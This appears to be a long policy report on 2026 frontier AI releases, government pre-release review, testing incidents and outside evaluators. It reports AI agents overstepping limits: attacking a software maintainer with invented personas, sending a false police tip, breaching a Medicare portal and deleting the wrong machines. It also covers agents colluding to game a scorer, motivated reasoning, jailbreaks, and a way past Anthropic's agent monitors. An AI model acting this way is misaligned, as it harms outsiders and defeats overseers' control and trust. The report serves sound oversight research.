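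The defenders' head start may have been short. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in mid-May, five weeks after the announcement, that outside testing suggested OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as powerful as Mythos Preview. Five weeks is useful to a company that can fix its own software in two weeks, but it does little for a volunteer maintainer with a hundred unread reports.

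### Objections to the preview

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* says Glasswing limited the model to a few major technology companies. These companies could secure their products before smaller rivals, and some sell security services. A small hospital or a regional water company had to wait. The inequality matters less when partners fix widely used software, since Firefox users get Mozilla's fixes without the model. It matters more for specialised software that only the hospital runs. Anthropic's expansion to 200 organisations helped, but the company still decided who could join.

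The restricted release also made Anthropic's claims harder to check. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that others could not evaluate. The complaint is only partly right, because AISI, Epoch AI and several partners tested the model. But they needed Anthropic's permission, and researchers without it could not try to repeat the results.

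Scarcity may also have helped Anthropic commercially. Companies and governments were eager to get the model, and the restriction was a sign to potential customers of how powerful it was. But the company gave away a lot of free use and turned down paying customers for two months, and commercial pressure could just as well have encouraged an early general release. Anthropic's motives are hard to establish from outside, and knowing them wouldn't determine whether the restriction was justified.

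Partners might also have come to depend on the model before anyone had finished evaluating it. Some had been using it for several weeks when Anthropic published the system card. In it, the company urged them not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that was hard to reverse. That was good advice, since the model's successor, Mythos 5, attacked a real software project during an AISI test in July.

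The export controls showed partners another risk of dependence. Partners lost Mythos 5 overnight because of a report about Fable 5's safeguards, while they were doing security work that the government itself considered important. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so partners could probably go back to Mythos Preview.

In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the "Specialized Access" tier of a larger programme, which offers approved security professionals Mythos 5.1 and future models. The limited preview became a permanent service for approved customers. That may well be the right way to supply a tool useful to both defenders and attackers, but Anthropic no longer has to decide at the end of a trial period whether to continue the members' access.

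## GPT-5.6 and the preview requested by the US government

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative. Eleven weeks later, on 26 June 2026, OpenAI launched its three GPT-5.6 models in a limited preview at the US government's request. Sol was the most capable, and Terra and Luna were cheaper. OpenAI released all three to the public on 9 July.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for the government to examine powerful AI models before release. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The government had considered a 90-day review period, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, but the order allowed only 30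 days.

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The benchmark would include a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and the developer and the government would together select "trusted partners" to receive it early. The order did not authorise any mandatory licence.

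The order places the 30 days before release to the other trusted partners, although news reports often described them as coming before public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft were already giving the government early access before the order, but Meta was not, according to a New York Times report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

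### Why the government asked for a preview

GPT-5.6 was ready before the framework was. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. TechSpot reported that officials feared attacks on critical public and military infrastructure. They hoped a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments could use the model.

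Outside tests gave these fears some support. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for the earlier GPT-5.5. But the sample was small and the network had weak defences. The security firm Irregular set Sol 197 challenges involving current software and hardware, and Sol solved 19. Some of the flaws it found were serious and previously unknown, though GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe ones.

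OpenAI rated Sol "High" for cybersecurity risk, below "Critical", the top level on its scale. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Sol found promising flaws in well-protected software, including browsers, but did not turn any into a complete working attack.

### Who chose the partners

Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that OpenAI sent names, the government gave feedback, and the first users were customers the government had approved. In teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*, Sam Altman is quoted as saying that extensive safety testing was not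 a bad idea, but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

When OpenAI announced the public release, a source told Axios (2026) that the administration had approved it. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models. That may be legally correct, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI also had reason to take a request seriously, because the government had used export controls against Anthropic two weeks earlier.

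Neither OpenAI nor the government published criteria for choosing partners. A company that wanted access could not tell whether it qualified, and a company the government rejected would not know what to change. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics were concerned there was also no appeal process.

Outsiders had used the model before the preview. Pietro Schirano, who runs a software company, wrote on the day of the public release that he had been testing it for months, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Another tester described losing access for a time. If Schirano is right, OpenAI started giving the model to outsiders well before the government began controlling access.

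### What the government tested

According to Axios's unnamed source, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GPT-5.6 before the public release, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI's July system card names several outside testers, including AISI and Irregular, but contains no CAISI results. The public therefore doesn't know what CAISI tested, what would have counted as a failure, or whether it recommended release.

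Altman called the government's technical capabilities impressive and said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. This is some evidence that the review affected the product, but Axios does not report what the changes were.

It is harder to tell whether the review affected the release date. Before the preview began, Altman told staff in a memo that he hoped to release the model a couple of weeks later, and OpenAI released it two weeks after the memo became public. The tests may have gone as well as he expected, or both sides may have more or less settled the date beforehand. The restricted period was also shorter than the dates suggest, because OpenAI began expanding preview access worldwide when it announced the public launch on 7 July (Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*), eleven days after the preview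 started.

### What changed between the two system cards

When OpenAI launched the preview, it promised an "expanded suite of evaluation results" with the broad release. The promise appeared in a passage about the model's performance. In its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company promised only an updated card.

The updated card adds a sixth main point, in which OpenAI says it is taking a more conservative approach and that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. OpenAI also lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The new point suggests that OpenAI tightened the safeguards during the preview, though it does not say in the card when it did so or whether the government had asked for it.

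The tenfold figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not say how much of the blocked activity was harmful. Suppose the old safeguards stopped 100 requests, 60 of them from attackers, and the new ones stop 1,000, 150 of them from attackers. Then 810 of the 900 additional blocks would interrupt legitimate work.

The preview could have provided this information, since OpenAI said one of its aims was to learn whether legitimate users could still work normally with the safeguards in place. In the July card, OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can cause friction but gives no figure for how often they interrupted the preview partners.

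Many of the other results are the same in both cards, including the scores for medical questions and for resisting instructions hidden in files or web pages. Both cards also include OpenAI's forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's ChatGPT replies would break the company's harassment policy. OpenAI made that forecast by having Sol answer old conversations with GPT-5.5. The preview could not test it because it did not include ChatGPT, where most people would use GPT-5.6. Partners could use the model only through OpenAI's developer interface and its coding tool, Codex.

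Codex users could have tested another of OpenAI's findings. Both cards warn that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user wanted in programming work, although this remained rare. In one internal case, a user told Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others and ran a destructive clean-up on those. The July card does not say whether preview partners saw similar behaviour. The government's review may not have covered such behaviour, since the order's benchmark concerns only cyber capabilities.

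### Jailbreaks found before release

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The best jailbreak it found initially allowed Sol to complete 10 per cent of a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 83 per cent when nothing blocked it. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, the same jailbreak worked on none of the tasks. Four private testing organisations also began looking for jailbreaks on 3 June, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch.

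AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits with little apparent loss of ability. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones. Real attackers would probably need longer, because AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and see how its classifiers labelled each request. Even so, AISI's results make OpenAI's success against its own best attack much less reassuring.

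OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that severe harm requires many successful steps and that its safeguards could interrupt an attacker at any of them. The company may be right, but it had not said beforehand how serious a jailbreak would have to be to delay the release. The government had not publicly set such a condition either.

### OpenAI's objection and the outside critics

OpenAI accepted the preview as the quickest way to a broad release, but said this kind of government control should not become "the long-term default". It argued that the restriction kept the best tools from developers, businesses and people defending computer systems. OpenAI also wanted to sell its product, but its argument about defenders has some force because its tests suggested that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks.

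In a policy proposal quoted on longform.social, OpenAI said the law should require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before release. CAISI would recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The public would know who evaluated a model, but a company could still ignore an unfavourable result.

Some critics thought the government had gone too far. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the United States had had an informal licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or transparency (Roytburg and Nolan). The events of that summer support him. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 as capable as Mythos 5, yet Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI a request. There may have been good reasons for the difference, since Anthropic had already released its models and the government had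 a report of a jailbreak, but no published rule explained it.

Others wanted stronger public oversight. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, argued that the work belonged in a civilian agency that people could question (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that favours stricter rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies could not work. Publishing the rules would partly address both complaints, but the two sides would still disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release.

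### The unpublished framework

On 4 August the White House showed AI companies the finished framework, which it did not plan to publish. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classified the benchmark and threshold, but not the framework. Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly from people who attended the meetings.

| | The order, June 2026 | The framework, as reported in August |
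|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capability | Closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks |
| Who decides or reviews | The NSA director decides which models qualify | Officials from various agencies review them |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release |
| Early partners | Developer and government select them together | Not public |

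Axios reported on 4 August that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excluded open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nolan notes that this would leave out the Chinese models that worried Washington most. Smaller companies also feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

During the review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. This would restrict internal deployment only late in development, because officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. Testing a nearly finished version makes the results more relevant to the public product. But by then employees may already have used the model for months, as OpenAI's did with Sol, and the company has little time to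 fix a serious problem before its planned launch.

Even the companies in the meeting did not get a copy of the final document. In September, Axios reported that the White House had not let them scan or photograph it, so they were largely relying on memory. Sources said it was still unclear how to approach the government or who would review the models. The framework also had no process for reporting incidents to the public.

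Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). There is a good case for some secrecy, since a public benchmark could show attackers what a model can do, and companies could train their models to pass it. But AISI's findings on GPT-5.6 are public without instructions for repeating the jailbreaks. The US government could similarly publish who tested a model, which version they tested, and whether they found a reason to delay it.

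By September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios described as the first model to reach the company's highest cybersecurity risk threshold. No public record appears to show whether it or its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went through the framework. Both may have, since Google also gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model in July. But the public knows more about the government's role in releasing Sol, which OpenAI had rated below that threshold, than about its role in releasing either Astra model.

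## AI tests that affected outsiders in 2026

A limited preview restricts who may use a model, but it does not protect people the model reaches while its developer or an evaluator is testing it. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, can send messages, fill in forms and break into websites, so a test on the live internet can affect anyone online. In 2026, agents being tested acted against a software maintainer, a police department and a government health agency, none of whom had agreed to take part.

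These tests exposed outsiders to some of the same risks as deployments, though they were not deployments themselves because nobody was using the models for their real purpose. In some cases, the risks came from models that no customer could use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the company's most severe case, an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

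### The British test of July 2026

UK AISI measures models' hacking skills on simulated computer networks. In July, while comparing two of these networks, it ran a challenge 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data. The *Incident Report* explains that AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. The institute also switched off the developers' filters against misuse, as it often did to measure a model's full ability.

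Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to other people to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

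On 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Before publishing its report on 4 August, the institute informed GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to notify the users involved. The institute found no resulting harm.

The institute wrote that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour in a controlled evaluation. But this test was meant to measure hacking skill, nobody was watching the agents as they worked, and the maintainer's own caution kept the code out. The institute acknowledged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. It had accepted the risk of giving weaker models open internet access and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

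It also had not told the agents to stay off outside systems or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve by permitted means. That explains only part of the behaviour, since some agents with correct instructions did the same.

A small supervised batch would probably have revealed the problem. If each Mythos 5 run had a nine in 43 chance of going wrong, there would have been about a 90 per cent chance of at least one failure in ten runs. That figure is rough because the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used. Even so, the institute could have watched the first ten runs live before deciding whether to allow the other 33.

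### Replaying the attack

During the test, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the episode for the institute to find out whether this explained the attack (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary, because it can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, while another AI system simulated the websites' replies so that nothing reached the internet.

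After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But even after 16, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 samples.

The model often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also use. All the invalid reasons the researchers identified favoured continuing the attack. They called this "motivated reasoning", though they had no access to the training data that might have shown its cause.

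Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day, 23 October. It wrote that Mythos 5's actions had gone beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. In July the company had described some similar incidents as closer to operational failures, because its models said they were attacking simulated targets. By September it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about what they believed. It now attributed those incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing a task.

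### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported a series of less serious cases in which Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, or evaded limits on its own web-browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States.

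The headline of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, fits only some of these actions, since sending a form is not a break-in, though it can still do harm. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. If a detective had taken the tip seriously, it could have wasted their time or brought suspicion on an innocent person.

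The police had asked the public for information about murders, but they had not agreed to receive tips made up by an AI system. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 had been on public sale since the previous October, so restricting the release of new models would not have prevented the incident.

Anthropic said it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It described the impact of all the cases as minimal but withheld most of the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. Withholding the names was considerate, but it leaves outsiders dependent on Anthropic's own account of the damage.

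### The Medicare portal

On 19 June an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been asked to research medical spending. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident "during internal training and evaluation", and Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) also describes training exercises to rate the performance of models. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. No customer was involved, and neither account suggests that OpenAI's staff needed the figures for their own work.

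Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, had not agreed to the exercise. The dates below come from official documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
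| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* that OpenAI had not known about the breach for months. OpenAI took at most eight weeks to find it, in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It then waited at least four weeks before telling the agency, which is harder to excuse than the time it took to find the breach.

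The company sent the news to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Researchers normally report weaknesses this way, but it is a poor way for a company to tell a government that the company's own agent has broken in. The Australian side was also slow, taking nine days to pass the message up to the prime minister's office.

OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information, but the agent did retrieve non-public data and create a small file on the server. The delay created a separate risk. The flaw was still there when the agency checked in September, so anyone else who discovered it could have used it for nearly three months, including the weeks when OpenAI knew and the agency did not.

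AISI told GitHub about its incident within a week. It could act quickly because it was investigating one set of 122 runs, while OpenAI was searching billions. But a company that runs billions of tests with internet access needs to detect intrusions as they happen, because website owners can't be expected to recognise them as experiments.

### Isolated tests and realistic ones

In September, Anthropic analysed four incidents in which its models had internet access during tests that were supposed to be offline. The models had been told they were offline. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused the fourth incident in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August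 because its first search had missed some records.

These tests did more damage than the British one, in which the connection was deliberate. Telling a model that it is offline can make an accidental connection more harmful, because the model may then act as if nobody can be hurt.

A test can avoid this danger if another AI system generates every reply, as in the institute's replay. But a model may notice that its surroundings are artificial, which can distort the result. It may attack targets more readily than it would attack real people if it thinks they are imaginary, or behave better than it would elsewhere if it suspects that its conduct is being tested.

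Järviniemi and colleagues encountered both problems when they tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each model had a hacking challenge to solve, and the researchers counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. They also checked the models' written reasoning for statements that the replies were fabricated.

| Model | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Stated that replies were fabricated |
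|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model nearly always said that what it was dealing with was made up, and it might attack real people less often. In an earlier report on the same model, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) noted that it continued to attack, though less often, when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. That is worrying even in a simulation, since an agent should follow such an instruction whether or not it thinks the website is real.

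The low figures for the newest Claude models have the opposite problem, because these models raised the possibility that their conduct was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer models behaved better. Anthropic credits improved training and has some evidence, since adding certain training exercises reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. AISI thinks the models may just have become better at recognising tests. Both explanations could be true, and simulations that the models recognise won't resolve the disagreement.

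### What safer testing costs

After the July incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its evaluations. It had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designed them. The pause lasted about two months, during which the institute had less evidence about the most dangerous abilities of new models.

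Anthropic went further by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This protects website owners, but it also removes a source of evidence about how Claude behaves on real websites, where customers will use it. Some of the conduct in the October report might never have appeared on a simplified copy of the web.

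Live monitoring would preserve more realism. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block an agent in the middle of a task, reliably caught the behaviour seen in its earlier incidents. A monitor that only read the records afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against relying on detection after the event. However, an evaluator who blocks an agent at its first forbidden step doesn't learn whether it would have stopped by itself at the second.

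Evaluators could recover some of the lost realism by recruiting people who agree to be targets. The institute could set up a real software project, with GitHub's permission and paid maintainers who know that some contributors may be AI agents. The agents would have access only to that project and a short list of sites for downloading tools. An agent might still notice how few sites it could reach, and the maintainers would probably be more suspicious than usual. Germany's Federal Police accepted a similar loss of realism when they tested facial recognition on volunteers at a Berlin station.

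## Outside evaluators of frontier models

AISI is one of a few outside organisations that test frontier models. These organisations mostly work by invitation, so a developer can decide which model they see, how long they have to test it, and how much of their findings they may publish.

### Government institutes and private evaluators

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, are government-funded bodies, but they still need developers' permission to test unreleased models. Public funding doesn't guarantee that the public sees the results. CAISI's findings on GPT-5.6, for example, do not appear in OpenAI's system card.

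METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do by themselves and how well developers control them. Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal.

Outside evaluators have usually tested a nearly finished model over the internet, often in a hurry. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites Apollo's warning that scheming may increase during training and then become hidden, because the model learns to phrase its reasoning innocently. More time with the finished model would not help evaluators notice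 this. They would need to test versions that the developer saved during training.

### METR's visits to Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Changing a single setting disguised an agent's activity so that the monitors were much less likely to check it. Simple tricks also got past the monitors, even after a warning about the attack. The software completely missed sub-agents, which an agent starts to do parts of a task, but Anthropic fixed that gap less than 24 hours after METR found it. METR called the settings flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so an evaluator sending prompts from outside would probably have missed it.

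In July and August, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI to investigate the intrusion into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible and were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

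| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Monitoring of internal agents | Agents' behaviour during the intrusion |
| People and time | One person, three weeks | Three people, six days |
| Access | Live monitoring systems | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files, but not the main model itself |
| Payment | METR's policy is to take none | None, but about $400,000 of free model use |
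| Developer's control over the text | Saw the findings first, and the report has redactions | Could redact almost anything non-public |

Three people could not read so many long transcripts, so METR needed the free model use to have AI agents do much of the analysis. It describes these agents as often unreliable.

Neither visit could have delayed a release. At Anthropic, METR was testing monitors rather than a model about to go on sale. METR arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, almost three weeks after the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the experiment. The agents had started exchanging messages the evening before the release.

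AISI found jailbreaks for Sol before its release, but OpenAI released it anyway. Company policies generally allow this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined the safety policies of twelve developers. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a decision. Under such a policy, an outside evaluator can report problems to managers, but the managers decide how to respond.

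### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

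A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying any misconduct in their dealings with METR. They also denied telling The Information, a technology news site, about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was hard to monitor. They feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni each gave a different account of why OpenAI dismissed them. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Korbak, in a meeting but not in writing, that the problem was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department never completed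 her later request to remove it. Balesni thought OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. In a public statement on 9 October, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI did not describe the violations or link them to METR.

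It is well established that OpenAI dismissed the three, that it said it did so over the handling of information, and that Korbak's work included dealing with METR. What they shared, whether it broke a rule, and whether contact with METR was the real reason are contested. Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be partly true, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it a document without the necessary approval. Contact with METR explains Wang's dismissal less well, since the reason she reports does not involve METR. METR should know what Korbak sent it, but ABC News quotes no comment from it.

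Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, the way it did so could make outside evaluation harder. METR relied on OpenAI's staff to answer questions and find missing records. Employees who don't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may send every answer to a lawyer first, or avoid working with evaluators at all.

### How evaluators lose independence

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on being invited back. In a footnote to the OpenAI report, METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with companies. It was aware that its conduct might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it hid a finding. The effect is more likely to be on emphasis and tone, which METR also adjusted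 after comments from OpenAI. METR deserves credit for disclosing this pressure, which other evaluators probably face without mentioning it.

Confidentiality terms also affect what the public learns. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. That statement is useful, but readers cannot verify it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. OpenAI did cite the investigation when it answered a congressman's questions about the incident. The Office of Representative Casar (2026) replied that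 the answer was insufficient and that OpenAI had failed to release the agents' logs.

Short deadlines can cause honest mistakes. METR at first thought "PHASEONE", a word in the agents' messages, referred to a stage of one of their projects. On its third visit, METR learned that PHASEONE was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the cheating. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan for METR to stay two days, METR might well have published the mistake.

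OpenAI also set the dates that METR could investigate, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. METR could therefore explain what the agents had done, but could not assess whether OpenAI should have caught them sooner or would catch them next time. The British police set similar limits when they asked the National Physical Laboratory about their cameras' accuracy but not about the cameras' effect on crime.

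An evaluator can also miss a serious gap when the developer chooses the question. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of internal agent activity, but according to Charnock and colleagues, its monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator asked only to check the percentage might have confirmed it without noticing that those tests were unmonitored.

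Evaluators' career hopes can also bias their work. Few people have the skills to evaluate frontier models, and developers want to hire them. Someone who hopes to work at OpenAI in two years has a reason to be lenient with it now, even without a job offer. Excluding everyone with ties to a developer would leave too few evaluators, so Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their ties. They also discuss making evaluators wait before joining a company they have assessed. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they supervised.

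### Seven questions about embedded assessments

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators much the same access as employees have, usually in the developer's offices. METR's visits to Anthropic and OpenAI were the first two such assessments at frontier AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed it to hosting evaluators permanently, with desks and company laptops. Sam Altman has promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Neither promise covers the details, which Charnock and colleagues organise into seven questions.

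| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on those agents, whether models behave as intended | At least these three |
| How should they gather information? | Testing systems, questioning staff, reading documents | All three, with the same access as comparable employees |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish agreed tests, permanently | Permanently |
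| When should assessments happen? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all four beforehand |
| What should they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the assessment took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
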